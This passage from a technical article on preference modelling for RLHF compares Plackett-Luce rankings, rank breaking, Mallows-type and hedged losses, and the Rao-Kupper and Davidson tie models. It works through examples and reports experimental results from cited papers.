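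The limit on winner-only answers applies to the worst case, where the items are close together. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, study the easier task of finding the single best item and give an algorithm for which the number of queries depends on the actual weights. That number includes the factor Θ/k, where k is the set size and Θ is the sum of the k largest weights. With sets of ten items and a best item of weight 1, the factor is 0.11 if the other items have weight 0.01 and 0.99 if they have weight 0.99. Large sets therefore save queries when one response is far better than the rest, because a single query then gives evidence against nine items.

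### Labelling cost

All these results count queries, and a query about nine responses takes longer than a query about two. Whether rankings save annotators time depends on which parts of the task take longest.

If annotators spend most of their time reading, rankings yield more information than separate pairs in the same time. A separate comparison yields half a pair's worth of information per response read, while a ranking of three yields 0.78, a ranking of four 0.96 and a ranking of nine 1.37. To match a ranking of nine with separate pairs of new responses, annotators would have to read about 25 responses. The best-of-four labels that Ziegler and colleagues collected are worth 1.5 pairs each, or 0.38 per response read, which is less than a separate comparison, though annotators don't have to reread the prompt. Ranking the other three responses as well would have raised the total to 3.83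 pairs.

If annotators spend most of their time deciding between responses, ranking loses its advantage over separate pairs. Four responses can be ordered in 24 ways, and four yes-or-no judgements can distinguish only 16 of them, so an annotator who sorts by comparing two at a time may need five judgements. The resulting ranking is worth 3.83 separate comparisons, less than five fresh comparisons would have been. For nine responses, the annotator may need at least 19 judgements to produce a ranking worth 12.3 separate comparisons, again less than the same number of fresh ones.

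Long rankings may also be less reliable. Zhu and colleagues restrict their analysis to small K because people can keep only a limited number of items in mind, and they cite a recommendation to ask about no more than seven. A ranking of nine responses also covers only one prompt, whereas 12 separate comparisons can cover 12. This matters because a reward model has to work on prompts it has never seen.

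In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) measured the benefit of longer rankings for a fixed number of queries. They simulated annotators who rank answers to questions according to the Plackett-Luce model. They then fitted the model to between 100 and 1,000 of these rankings and measured the fraction of answer pairs that it put in the wrong order. Rankings of three gave fewer errors than pairs on all three datasets. A second experiment used the rankings from two of the datasets, where each question has about a hundred ranked answers, and longer rankings again gave fewer errors. These results agree with the Fisher calculation, since a longer query contains more judgements.

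The main proposal is a method for choosing which answers to show the annotator. It looks for sets whose answers differ in as many features as possible, and these sets beat random ones throughout. With 100 answers there are about 17 trillion sets of ten, so the method searches a random sample of them.

### Rankings from a vision-language model

The cost argument changes when a machine does the labelling, since it can rank several items in one call. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) tested this kind of labelling on three simulated robot-arm tasks: opening a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that accepts images, ranked sets of three, four or five camera images by how close the robot was to finishing. Training alternated between fitting a reward model to these rankings and using that model to train the robot.

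The experiment compared the full likelihood with rank breaking, using the same ranking length, number of calls, random choice of images and five random seeds for both. A third arm used single pairs, with the same number of calls. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, with four calls in each of 182 rounds. The table gives the average percentage of test episodes in which the trained robot succeeded.

| Task | Full likelihood, rankings of 3 / 4 / 5 | Rank breaking, rankings of 3 / 4 / 5 | Single pairs |
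|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 74 / 86 / 81 | 83 / 84 / 89 | 89 |
| Close door | 40 / 48 / 54 | 44 / 52 / 47 | 39 |
| Press button | 22 / 41 / 26 | 36 / 45 / 7 | 38 |

Rank breaking did better than the full likelihood in six of the nine matched comparisons, and averaged 54% against 52% over all nine. The largest difference in favour of the full likelihood was on the button task with rankings of five, 26% against 7%, with a p-value of 0.045. Katkuri and colleagues' correction for the nine tests raises the p-value to 0.405, though they still give the result some weight in their discussion.

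More surprisingly, robots trained on single pairs did about as well overall as those trained on rankings for the same number of calls, even though a ranking of five should be worth 5.4 separate pairs at equal rewards. Chance could have hidden a real benefit, because success rates varied widely between seeds, with standard errors of up to 22 percentage points. The model's rankings may also have been less reliable for longer lists, or something other than the number of labels may have limited the robots. When the researchers cut the calls to one ranking of three per round, success at opening the drawer fell to 49% with the full likelihood and 55% with rank breaking, with some runs failing completely and others doing very well.

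The predicted loss from breaking rankings of three to five items into pairs was only 4% to 8%, so an experiment with five seeds had no realistic chance of detecting a difference between the two estimators. Katkuri and colleagues also report that Lee, Yi and Oh found rank breaking faster to compute and better in practice than the full likelihood, while proving that longer rankings can make learning more efficient. For rankings of three to five items, a developer gives up little by choosing whichever loss function is more convenient.

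### Telling groups of annotators apart

Rankings can also reveal opposing groups of annotators that no number of anonymous pairs can. Suppose half the annotators have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half have exactly the opposite rewards. The two halves cancel out on every pair, so each response wins 50% of the time, just as it would if the annotators had no preferences at all. Adding more responses or more pairs doesn't change this.

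Rankings of three items distinguish these populations. If nobody has a preference, each of the six possible orders appears 16.7% of the time. In the divided population, the orders ABC and CBA each appear 25.5% of the time, and the other four appear 12.2% each. Each ranking contains several judgements by the same person, so it shows which preferences go together. A dataset of pairs can show some of this too, if it records who made each judgement and each annotator labels enough related pairs.

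Raheja and Pochhi state the general result as a requirement for "rankings over three or more responses", but three may not be enough. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts an older theorem about mixtures in which each annotator belongs to one of k groups and each group has its own Plackett-Luce model. If the rankings contain 2k − 1 responses or fewer, some different mixtures produce exactly the same data. Two groups therefore require rankings of at least four responses, and four groups require at least eight.

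Rankings of three responses can't always distinguish two populations, even when each consists of just two groups of equal size. Suppose that in one population, half the people rank A, B, C, D and half rank B, A, D, C. In the other, half rank A, B, D, C and half rank B, A, C, D. The populations differ only in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. A ranking of three responses never includes both of those pairs, so it can't show which population it came from, but a single ranking of all four can.

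Few datasets have rankings of eight responses, so Li and colleagues lengthen their rankings by having the base language model write extra responses, which they place below all the ranked ones in no particular order. They fit the mixture by alternating between estimating which group each ranking came from and refitting each group's model. To save computation, they run the model in full on only a few responses per prompt and approximate the scores of the rest.

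The researchers tested their method on UltraFeedback, a dataset that ranks four responses per prompt on helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. They treated each criterion as a group of annotators and kept only prompts on which the criteria disagreed. Their method assigned 70.9% of the rankings to the right criterion. Three methods based on mixtures of Bradley-Terry models assigned about 27% correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On Persona, a dataset of pairwise choices from which they took 12 demographic profiles, their method scored 57.1% and the others at most 19.6%.

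The method also predicted preferences within each group better. On UltraFeedback it ordered 75.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 60.6% for the best Bradley-Terry mixture and 63.3% for the best single model. When parts of the method were removed one at a time, accuracy fell most, to 65.5%, with a single model instead of a mixture. It fell to 70.7% without the generated responses and to 71.6% with the rankings broken into pairs. Most of the improvement therefore came from modelling the groups separately, and the Plackett-Luce likelihood contributed a few points.

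Li and colleagues prove that lengthened rankings can identify the groups, but the proof assumes that any response, including a generated one, could rank first. Their procedure always puts the generated responses last, so the proof doesn't strictly cover their training data. In a check with a separate ranking model, 81% of the generated responses scored below the originals. The other 19% are errors that the method feeds into every group's rewards. Asking annotators to rank more responses would avoid those errors, at the labelling cost described above.

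## When people's rankings break the Plackett-Luce assumptions

The efficiency figures for rankings hold only if annotators behave as the Plackett-Luce model describes. They may not if a list contains nearly identical items, or if they sort from the bottom up, take less care over the lower ranks, or let one opinion affect every comparison in a ranking. The damage to the learned rewards depends partly on whether the developer fits the reward model to the whole ranking, the pairs it implies, or only the top choice.

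### Near-copies on the list

Suppose an annotator finds responses X and Y equally good and picks each half the time. If we add Y′, a copy of Y with one comma moved, all three rewards are equal, so the Plackett-Luce model lowers X's chance of coming first from 1/2 to 1/3. But the annotator still has only two meaningfully different answers to choose between and may keep picking X half the time. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. In the usual textbook version, a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and the model predicts that painting half the buses blue lowers the chance of driving from 1/2 to 1/3.

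Economists call the property that fails here independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is another name for Luce's axiom. The random utility version wrongly assumes that the noise is independent, since an annotator who likes Y more than usual today will also like Y′ more than usual. If s is McFadden's index of similarity between the two copies, X comes first with probability 1 / (1 + 2^(1−s)), which is 33% at a similarity of 0, 41% at 0.5, and close to 50% for near-perfect copies.

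Developers who sample several responses from one language model are likely to get near-copies. If Y′ is a near-copy of Y, and an annotator is equally likely to prefer X or Y, then in the extreme case the annotator always ranks Y and Y′ next to each other, and X comes first half the time and last half the time. The correct reward gap between X and Y is 0, but the fitted gap depends on the fitting method.

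| What the developer fits | Fitted gap, X minus Y |
|---|---|
| Top choice only | +0.69 |
| Implied pairs | 0 |
| Full ranking | −0.25 |

If the developer uses only the top choice, X appears to be worth both copies together, which puts it ahead of each by log 2. The full likelihood instead underrates X. Whenever one copy comes first, the other always comes second, and the likelihood counts this as another loss for X. Rank breaking estimates the gap correctly because X ranks above each copy exactly half the time. It loses a little efficiency when the Plackett-Luce model holds, but it is the safest of the three methods here.

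Some statistical models let similar options share noise. *A Discrete Choice Model for Ordered Alternatives* does this for options with a natural order, where neighbours resemble each other, and provides a test for whether independence fails. Its abstract describes the results of its two empirical applications as rather unsatisfactory. For rankings, Stata's *Intro 6 — Models for rank-ordered alternatives* covers a probit model, which replaces the Gumbel noise with normal noise that can be correlated between options. These models suit a small, fixed set of options. A reward model must score new responses, so it would have to predict from the texts how strongly their noise is correlated. Removing near-copies before annotators see the list is simpler.

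### Sorting from the bottom up

An annotator may find it easier to discard bad responses than to pick the best, and discarding the worst first changes the probabilities of rankings. With rewards of 2, 0 and 0 for A, B and C, the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.393 if the annotator picks the best first and 0.412 if the annotator discards the worst first. The two procedures differ more in the probability that A is ranked last.

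| Place of A | Best first | Worst first |
|---|---|---|
| First | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| Second | 18.8% | 11.2% |
| Last | 2.5% | 6.3% |

Whether annotators rank best-first or worst-first, A ranks above B 88% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a gap of 2. Ranking worst-first reverses the sign of the Gumbel noise, but the difference between two noise terms has the same distribution. Rank breaking therefore recovers the right gaps even if the developer doesn't know which order the annotator used. Fitting the best-first model to worst-first rankings gives a gap of 1.98 with the full likelihood, which is nearly right, and 2.24 with only the top choice.

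Francis, Dittrich and Hatzinger (2010), in *Modeling Heterogeneity in Ranked Responses by Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood*, object to choice-based models because ranking from best to worst and from worst to best can give different estimates. Their data come from a 2001 European survey that asked people to rank six sources of scientific information, including television, newspapers and the internet. They assume that a respondent compares every pair, repeating the comparisons until they form a consistent ranking. This gives the model mentioned earlier, which rescales the products of pairwise probabilities to sum to 1.

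The rescaled model treats the top and bottom of a ranking alike, but it requires a sum over every possible order, 720 of them for six items. The reward gap between two items is also no longer the log-odds of preferring one to the other. With rewards of 2, 0 and 0 for items A, B and C, A ranks above B 93% of the time, whereas log-odds of 2 would give 88%.

### Less care over the lower places

Economists and marketing researchers have the longest experience fitting the Plackett-Luce model to people's rankings. They call it the rank-ordered logit or exploded logit, and Stata's *rologit — Rank-ordered logistic regression* lists both names alongside Plackett-Luce. If the model is right, ignoring the lower places makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them. So one way to test the model is to fit it to the top choices, add the lower places one at a time, and see whether the estimates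 move.

People's rankings often break the Plackett-Luce assumptions. In 1982, the marketing researchers Chapman and Staelin tested one of these, that the parameters are equal across places, and recommended using only as many of the top places as passed the test. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, studied rankings of eight mobile telephones and found that the estimated coefficients shrank towards zero as they included more places. The usual explanation is that people know what they like best and order the rest with less care, which adds noise and makes the fitted gaps smaller.

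Hausman and Ruud's remedy lets the amount of noise differ between places in the ranking. It multiplies every reward in the Plackett-Luce formula at the kth choice by a scale s_k, with s_1 fixed at 1 and the other scales estimated from the data. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise doubles at the second choice, so that s_2 is 0.5. Once A has come first, the annotator puts B above C 62% of the time instead of 73%. A developer who fits the ordinary model to many such rankings will learn a gap of 0.98 between A and B but only 0.60 between B and C, although both true gaps are 1.

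Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, show that coefficients can shrink even when rankings are perfectly consistent, if the noise doesn't follow the Gumbel distribution. Shrinking coefficients therefore don't prove that people rank carelessly. In their example, three options have average utilities of 2.22, 1.11 and 0. Each person draws one noisy utility per option and ranks the options by those utilities. The noise has the variance the model assumes but a different shape. The table gives the estimates that the model approaches with unlimited data.

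| True noise | Estimates from the top choice | Estimates from the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.21 and 1.27 | 1.85 and 0.88 |
| Normal | 2.33 and 1.30 | 1.97 and 0.95 |

With uniform noise, the fit to full rankings also predicts that the worst option will be ranked first 10.3% of the time, compared with the true figure of 7.3%. Stage-specific scales would absorb some of this error, but it would be a mistake to read them as a measure of annotators' care. Yan and Yoo also point out that no distribution of noise on a single set of utilities produces a formula with different coefficients at each stage. To justify such a formula, a developer has to assume that annotators form a new impression of the remaining options every time they choose.

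Hausman and Ruud also developed an estimator that works even when the assumed noise distribution is wrong. It recovers only the ratios between coefficients, and only for features that vary continuously. Ratios would be enough for a reward model, since adjusting β can compensate for a uniform rescaling of the rewards, but the method is for linear models and doesn't apply directly to a neural network.

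An easier option is to truncate the rankings to their top few places. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a Mallows-type loss on five responses per prompt and varied the number of ranked places. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, a judge model compared the trained model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's. The trained model's length-adjusted win rate was 39.2% with only the best response, 42.0% with the top two, 41.1% with the top three and 39.9% with the full order. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts, the top three did best, but the confidence intervals overlap.

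A reward model produced these rankings, so tired annotators can't explain the decline. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to order, which could apply to a machine as well. Severe truncation may also worsen other problems that this experiment doesn't measure, because near-copies and bottom-up sorting both distort the top choice more than they distort the full ranking.

### One annotator behind every comparison

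In the Plackett-Luce model, the order of A and B is independent of the order of C and D in the same ranking. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) uses this independence in a theoretical analysis of how many questions a learner must ask. The paper's algorithm compares a new item with a fixed reference item many times. With lists of K items, it can put K/2 copies of each item in one list and get K/2 independent comparisons, which reduces the number of questions by a factor roughly proportional to K.

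They then warn that the saving "might be an artifact of the PL model", because a person is unlikely to rank the copies independently. For example, suppose a list contains five copies of A and five of B, with a reward gap of 1. If each copy of A is paired with a copy of B, the probability under the model that A wins all five pairs is only 21%. A real annotator who prefers A would put all five copies of A on top, so the list would provide only as much information as one comparison.

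Even when a list contains no duplicates, one annotator's taste can affect all the comparisons in it. An annotator who values brevity will tend to favour the shorter of A and B and also the shorter of C and D. If the outcomes of those two comparisons have a correlation of 0.3, together they are worth 2 / 1.3 = 1.54 independent comparisons instead of 2. The earlier figures for the worth of a ranking are therefore too high when tastes differ between annotators. The same problem arises with separate pairs if one person labels them all, so a fair comparison of the two formats should use the same number of annotators for each.

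### Mallows-type models

Several recent training losses change or drop the Plackett-Luce formula. They were tested on rankings derived from machine scores, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well they would work with the ways people rank.

A Mallows-type model starts from one central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it. The probability of a ranking is proportional to q^distance, where q is between 0 and 1. The original Mallows model counts the pairs that are out of order. Feng and Tang (2022), in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices*, use a distance that looks only at neighbours in the ranking and charges more for a wrong order near the top. The probability of choosing a response from a set of m then has a simple form:

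q^h / (1 + q + … + q^(m−1)),

where h is the number of responses in the set that stand higher in the central ranking. In a pair, the better response wins with probability 1 / (1 + q), however much better it is. The model uses only the order of the responses, so mistaken judgements about the size of a gap can't mislead it, but it can't learn the size of a gap from choice frequencies either.

The Mallows model doesn't solve the problem of near-copies. It multiplies a ranking's probability by q for each pair ordered differently from a central ranking. If q is 0.9 and X is just above Y in the central ranking, X ranks first 53% of the time against Y alone, but 37% of the time when a copy of Y is added just below Y.

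For full rankings, the neighbour-based distance can also make moving the best response to last place more probable than swapping the top two. If the central ranking is A, B, C and q is 0.5, the ranking B, A, C has probability 9.5%, while B, C, A has probability 19.0% because its one wrongly ordered pair of neighbours is lower down. It is hard to imagine an annotator who behaves like this. The formula for a single choice looks much more natural, but a loss for the top two or more places has the same problem.

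Tang and Feng turned this model into a loss for language models, with the DPO log-probability ratio as the score. The loss penalizes each comparison the language model gets wrong, using a logistic curve to smooth the jump between right and wrong. The gradient for a pair is then proportional to σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), where d is the winner's score minus the loser's. This factor is 0.25 when the scores are equal but only 0.10 when the pair is in the wrong order by 2, compared with 0.88 for the Bradley-Terry loss. Labels that strongly contradict the model therefore have little effect on training, which helps when the label is wrong but slows learning when the model is wrong.

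The table gives win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The labels for the top two places come from lists of five.

| Loss | Labels | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | One pair | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO | All pairs implied by the top two | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| Plackett-Luce | Top two | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Mallows-type | One pair | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
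| Mallows-type | Top two | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

The Mallows-type loss led DPO by 13 points on the raw AlpacaEval score but by less than one point after adjusting for length, so longer answers probably account for much of the difference. With a single pair per prompt, the Mallows-type loss did about as well as the Plackett-Luce loss with the top two places, which suggests that the shape of the loss mattered at least as much as the richer labels. On another model, Gemma-2-9B-it, DPO had the higher length-adjusted score, 58.0% against 55.6%.

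DPO on the implied pairs trailed the full Plackett-Luce likelihood by about 6 to 9 points on all three measures, a surprisingly large gap given that the efficiency calculations put rank breaking only slightly behind. Those calculations concern the precision of estimated rewards, and evidently they don't predict how well a language model will perform after training directly on the pairs.

### Training against the least likely ranking

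The hedged Plackett-Luce loss of Wu and colleagues, described earlier, gives weight ρ to the least likely ranking and 1 − ρ to the observed one. This is equivalent to letting an adversary, with probability ρ, replace the annotator's ranking.

The hedge shrinks the reward gaps, and the effect is easiest to calculate for pairs. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and ρ is 0.05. With unlimited data, a true gap of 3 becomes 2.25 and a gap of 1 becomes 0.82. If annotators choose the more popular response less than about 52.6% of the time, the fitted gap is exactly 0. Responses stay in the same order except where these small gaps become ties, but the spacing between them changes unevenly.

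Wu and colleagues tested the loss on UltraFeedback's lists of four responses by corrupting the training rankings in two ways. One swapped the two neighbours with the closest scores. The other moved a lower response into first place. They then measured agreement with uncorrupted rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for Qwen3-8B when the corruption affected every training ranking:

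| Training rankings | Ordinary Plackett-Luce | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Close neighbours swapped | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Lower response moved to first | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

The hedge slightly worsens results on clean data. It helps noticeably only when the top places are badly wrong, and even then agreement stays low. Doubling ρ turns that gain into a loss. A developer would need a set of reliable rankings to tune ρ. Also, annotators who order the lower places carelessly make milder errors than the adversary does.

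The hedge helped more than extra responses did in a second experiment, where the language model generated its own responses during training and a reward model ranked them. Without the hedge, GPT-4 preferred Qwen3-8B's answer to the dataset's chosen response 25.0% of the time after training on lists of two responses, and 23.8% after training on lists of four. With ρ at 0.05, the shares were 27.7% for lists of two and 28.9% for lists of four.

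### Separating high ranks from low ones

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, do not use a formula for how annotators choose. They build two collections from the rankings, one of responses in the preferred role and one of responses in the role of a lower-ranked alternative. Training then fits response scores that distinguish the two collections, which amounts to estimating an f-divergence, a general measure of how much two distributions differ.

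In a list of three, the best response appears only in the first collection and the worst only in the second. With Haldar and colleagues' weights, the middle response makes up 3/9 of the first collection and 2/9 of the second, so on balance training pushes its score up slightly. Each response's term in the loss depends on its own score, whereas the Plackett-Luce loss depends on differences between scores.

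Under their main theorem, the best possible scores never reverse the true order, provided that the weights favour higher ranks. The language model's probabilities also follow this order if β is small enough. But the theorem assumes that a fixed utility determines every ranking without noise, so it doesn't cover annotators who waver or disagree. It also allows different responses to have equal scores, and the version based on total variation distance comes close to producing them because its loss is linear in σ(score). At the optimum, each response's score is as high or as low as it can go, depending only on which collection the response appears in more often. The reverse-KL version has finite scores, equal to the logarithm of the ratio between the response's frequencies in the two collections. That ratio depends on which other responses were in the lists, so it isn't a log-odds of preference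 either.

In the experiments, five language models of varying ability answered each prompt, and a reward model ranked the answers. The table gives the percentage of AlpacaEval instructions on which a judge preferred the trained model to the same model before training.

| Loss | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 8B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 81.2 | 55.3 | 65.8 | 94.8 |
| Reverse KL | 70.1 | 51.2 | 69.1 | 88.3 |
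| Mallows-type | 58.8 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 83.2 |
| Plackett-Luce | 56.5 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |

In a separate test on the Qwen model, longer lists improved both the total variation loss and the Plackett-Luce loss. This seems to conflict with Tang and Feng's finding that the top two places were enough, but Haldar and colleagues varied the number of responses rather than the number of places used from a fixed list. They also kept only rankings in which the reward model scored neighbouring responses well apart. This filter removed the lists whose order was most doubtful, including those in which a human annotator might have called two responses equally good.

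## Ties as a third outcome: the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

Suppose an annotator compares the careful answer about the South African president (A) with the bare name "Cyril Ramaphosa" (B) and says that neither is better. The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published one of the two standard ways to add it in 1967, and Roger Davidson published the other in 1970. Each adds a single number to the model to set how readily annotators declare ties. The two methods differ in how they treat the remaining wins and losses.

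### A threshold of perception

In the random utility account, the annotator perceives a noisy gap, d + ε, where ε is the difference between two Gumbel draws and follows the logistic distribution. A Bradley-Terry annotator prefers A whenever the perceived gap is above zero, however slightly. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe how Rao and Kupper changed this rule, starting from a formula in a 1953 paper by Bradley on taste tests. Rao and Kupper argued that some judges' senses aren't sharp enough to detect a small difference. They therefore introduced a threshold, α, and assumed that a judge who perceives a gap smaller than α in either direction declares a tie. This gives

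P(A preferred) = σ(d − α)

P(B preferred) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α)

The probability that A wins follows the Bradley-Terry curve, shifted to the right by α. When α = 0, there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

The threshold α and the reward gap d are both measured in units of the annotator's noise. Suppose α is 1.10, so equally good responses tie half the time. If annotators became more careful and their noise halved, while the smallest difference they cared to report stayed the same, both d and α would double. Ties between equally good responses would rise from 50% to 80%, while ties between responses with an original gap of 3 would fall from 11% to 2%. A high tie rate on close pairs can therefore be a sign of careful annotators.

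If the threshold model is right, the tie option also gives the developer more information than forced choice. At a threshold of 1.10, one judgement gives about an eighth more Fisher information about the gap when the responses are equal, and twice as much when the gap is 2. The benefit is larger at a gap of 2 because nearly all forced choices there favour A, whereas annotators with a tie option still divide between "A is better" and "no difference". This calculation treats the threshold as known, which is reasonable when many pairs share it.

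### Ties that leave the odds alone

Davidson started from Luce's axiom. If a tie is another option, adding it shouldn't change the ratio of A's win probability to B's, which stays at e^d. Davidson also required the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities (the square root of their product).

These two requirements determine the formula. Write λ for a response's strength, the exponential of its reward. The win probabilities must be proportional to λ_A and λ_B, so the tie probability is proportional to √(λ_A λ_B), with some constant δ in front. Dividing by the sum makes the three add up to 1. In terms of the reward gap,

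P(A preferred) = e^(d/2) / [ e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + δ ]

P(tie) = δ / [ e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + δ ]

Here are the two models side by side, with ν = e^α for Rao and Kupper's threshold:

| | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred | λ_A / (λ_A + νλ_B) | λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + δ√(λ_A λ_B)) |
| Tie | (ν² − 1) λ_A λ_B / [(λ_A + νλ_B)(λ_B + νλ_A)] | δ√(λ_A λ_B) / (λ_A + λ_B + δ√(λ_A λ_B)) |
| Becomes Bradley-Terry when | ν = 1 | δ = 0 |
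| Tie probability for equal responses | (ν − 1) / (ν + 1) | δ / (2 + δ) |
| Equal responses tie half the time when | ν = 3 | δ = 2 |

Papers define the Davidson constant in different ways. Chen and colleagues use a constant equal to half of δ, so their value of 1 corresponds to 2 in the table. They assume that equally good responses tie half the time and report that this worked well without tuning in experiments on translation and summarization.

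The two models can give different reward gaps for the same judgements. Suppose annotators prefer A 50% of the time, prefer B 20% of the time and declare a tie in the other 30%. In the Davidson model, the gap is the log of the ratio of wins to losses, log(50/20), or 0.92. In the Rao-Kupper model, it is halfway between the log-odds that A wins and the log-odds that A doesn't lose, which gives 0.69. With only one pair, both models reproduce the three percentages exactly, so these data don't favour either gap.

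### A gap of 1 under both models

The next table sets both models so that equal responses tie half the time, and then widens the gap.

| Reward gap | Rao-Kupper: win / tie / loss | Davidson: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 / 0.500 / 0.250 | 0.250 / 0.500 / 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.475 / 0.415 / 0.109 | 0.387 / 0.470 / 0.143 |
| 3 | 0.870 / 0.114 / 0.016 | 0.668 / 0.298 / 0.033 |

At a gap of 1, the odds of a win to a loss are 4.35 to 1 in the Rao-Kupper model and 2.72 to 1 in the Davidson model. The Davidson odds are e to 1, the same as without ties. The Rao-Kupper odds are higher because the threshold removes the judgements in which the annotator barely perceived a difference, which were the most likely to be wrong.

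Part of the difference is only a matter of units. If annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model with a gap of 1, and a developer fits the Davidson model with δ fixed at 2, the best-fitting gap is 1.54. At that gap, the Davidson probabilities of a win, tie and loss are 0.467, 0.433 and 0.100, which are very close to the true ones. True gaps of 2 and 3 become 3.23 and 5.08. The ratio of the fitted gap to the true gap rises slightly, from about 1.5 to 1.7, but a developer could correct for most of the difference in scale by adjusting the penalty strength β.

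Rescaling can't remove the effect of the annotators' readiness to declare ties. If new instructions raised the tie rate for equal responses from 50% to 80%, the Rao-Kupper odds at a gap of 1 would rise from 4.35 to 5.91, while the Davidson odds would stay at 2.72. A developer could test which prediction holds by giving the same pairs to annotators under strict and lenient instructions and comparing the wins and losses after excluding ties.

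### The pull of a tied pair

A tie label trains the reward model to bring two scores together, which no single win label can do. Chen and colleagues derive the gradients of both models. For a tied pair in the Rao-Kupper model, the push on the reward gap (A's reward minus B's) equals the model's probability that B wins minus its probability that A wins. In the Davidson model, it is half that difference. In both models, the push is zero when the rewards are equal and otherwise moves the gap towards zero.

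With the same settings as before, the pushes are as follows. A positive number moves the gap in A's favour.

| Current gap | A wins: Bradley-Terry | A wins: Rao-Kupper | A wins: Davidson | Tie: Rao-Kupper | Tie: Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +0.88 | +0.96 | +0.73 | +0.67 | +0.23 |
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.75 | +0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.12 | +0.29 | +0.27 | −0.67 | −0.23 |

When the gap is small, a tie pulls the two rewards together three times as hard in the Rao-Kupper model as in the Davidson model. As the gap grows very large, the pull levels off at 1 in the Rao-Kupper model and 0.5 in the Davidson model. A win for A also pushes the rewards apart harder in the Rao-Kupper model, because A's lead has to exceed the threshold. If one annotator prefers A and another declares a tie on the same pair, the push and pull balance at a gap of 1.27 in the Rao-Kupper model and 2.20 in the Davidson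 model. If both preferred A, the best gap would be infinite in both models, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

To train a reward model with ties, a developer puts the new win formula into the loss and adds −log P(tie) for each tied pair. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, do this with the Rao-Kupper formulas, which they call the Bradley-Terry model with ties. They also prove that reward gaps shrink if annotators who see no difference must pick a winner at random. The same losses work in DPO.

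### Ties from a judge that changes its mind

The labels can also come from a language model. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), a small Gemma 4 model writes eight arguments about each moral dilemma and then judges them against each other. It compares all 28 pairs in both orders, because language models often favour a text for its position. If the verdict changes with the order, the researchers record a tie. They fit Rao-Kupper strengths to the results, subtract a penalty for length and use the difference as the reward in reinforcement learning. A prior keeps the strengths near a neutral value, so that an argument that wins every comparison doesn't get an infinite strength.

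These ties have little to do with a threshold. On 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated, the untrained model gave no consistent winner for 33.5%. It output an explicit tie for only 3.6% of all pairs, and the other pairs without a consistent winner were reversals.

In theory, the Davidson model describes such reversals well. Suppose each verdict independently follows the Bradley-Terry model with a gap of g, plus a bonus of b for whichever argument comes first. A wins in both orders with probability σ(g + b) · σ(g − b), which expands to exactly the Davidson formula with d = 2g and δ = e^b + e^(−b). With no position bias, δ is 2 and equal arguments tie half the time. A stronger bias makes δ larger, so the tie parameter measures the bias, which doesn't affect the odds of winning to losing. The match is only approximate in practice because real verdicts on the same two texts are unlikely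 to be independent. For rewards fitted this way, the choice between the models may matter little because their probabilities are similar after rescaling.

### Rankings with ties

Annotators who rank several responses may also want to rank some of them equally. Allowing ties adds many possible outcomes. Henderson (2022), in *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties*, counts 541 ways to order five items when ties are allowed, compared with 120 without ties. For ten items, there are over 102 million, compared with 3.6 million.

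A perceptual threshold doesn't extend directly to rankings. Suppose an annotator with a threshold of 1 has noisy utilities of 2.0, 1.3 and 0.6 for A, B and C. A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. No ranking, with or without ties, is consistent with all three judgements, so the model would need another rule for grouping tied items.

Davidson's approach extends more easily. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, by David Firth, Ioannis Kosmidis and Heather Turner, lets the annotator choose a group of winners at each stage. A group of t responses has a weight of

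δ_t × exp(average reward of the group),

where δ_1 is 1 and each larger group size has its own tie parameter. The probability of choosing a group is its weight divided by the total weight of all possible groups. The annotator then removes the group and chooses again from the rest. With two responses this is the Davidson model, and with every tie parameter at zero it is the Plackett-Luce model.

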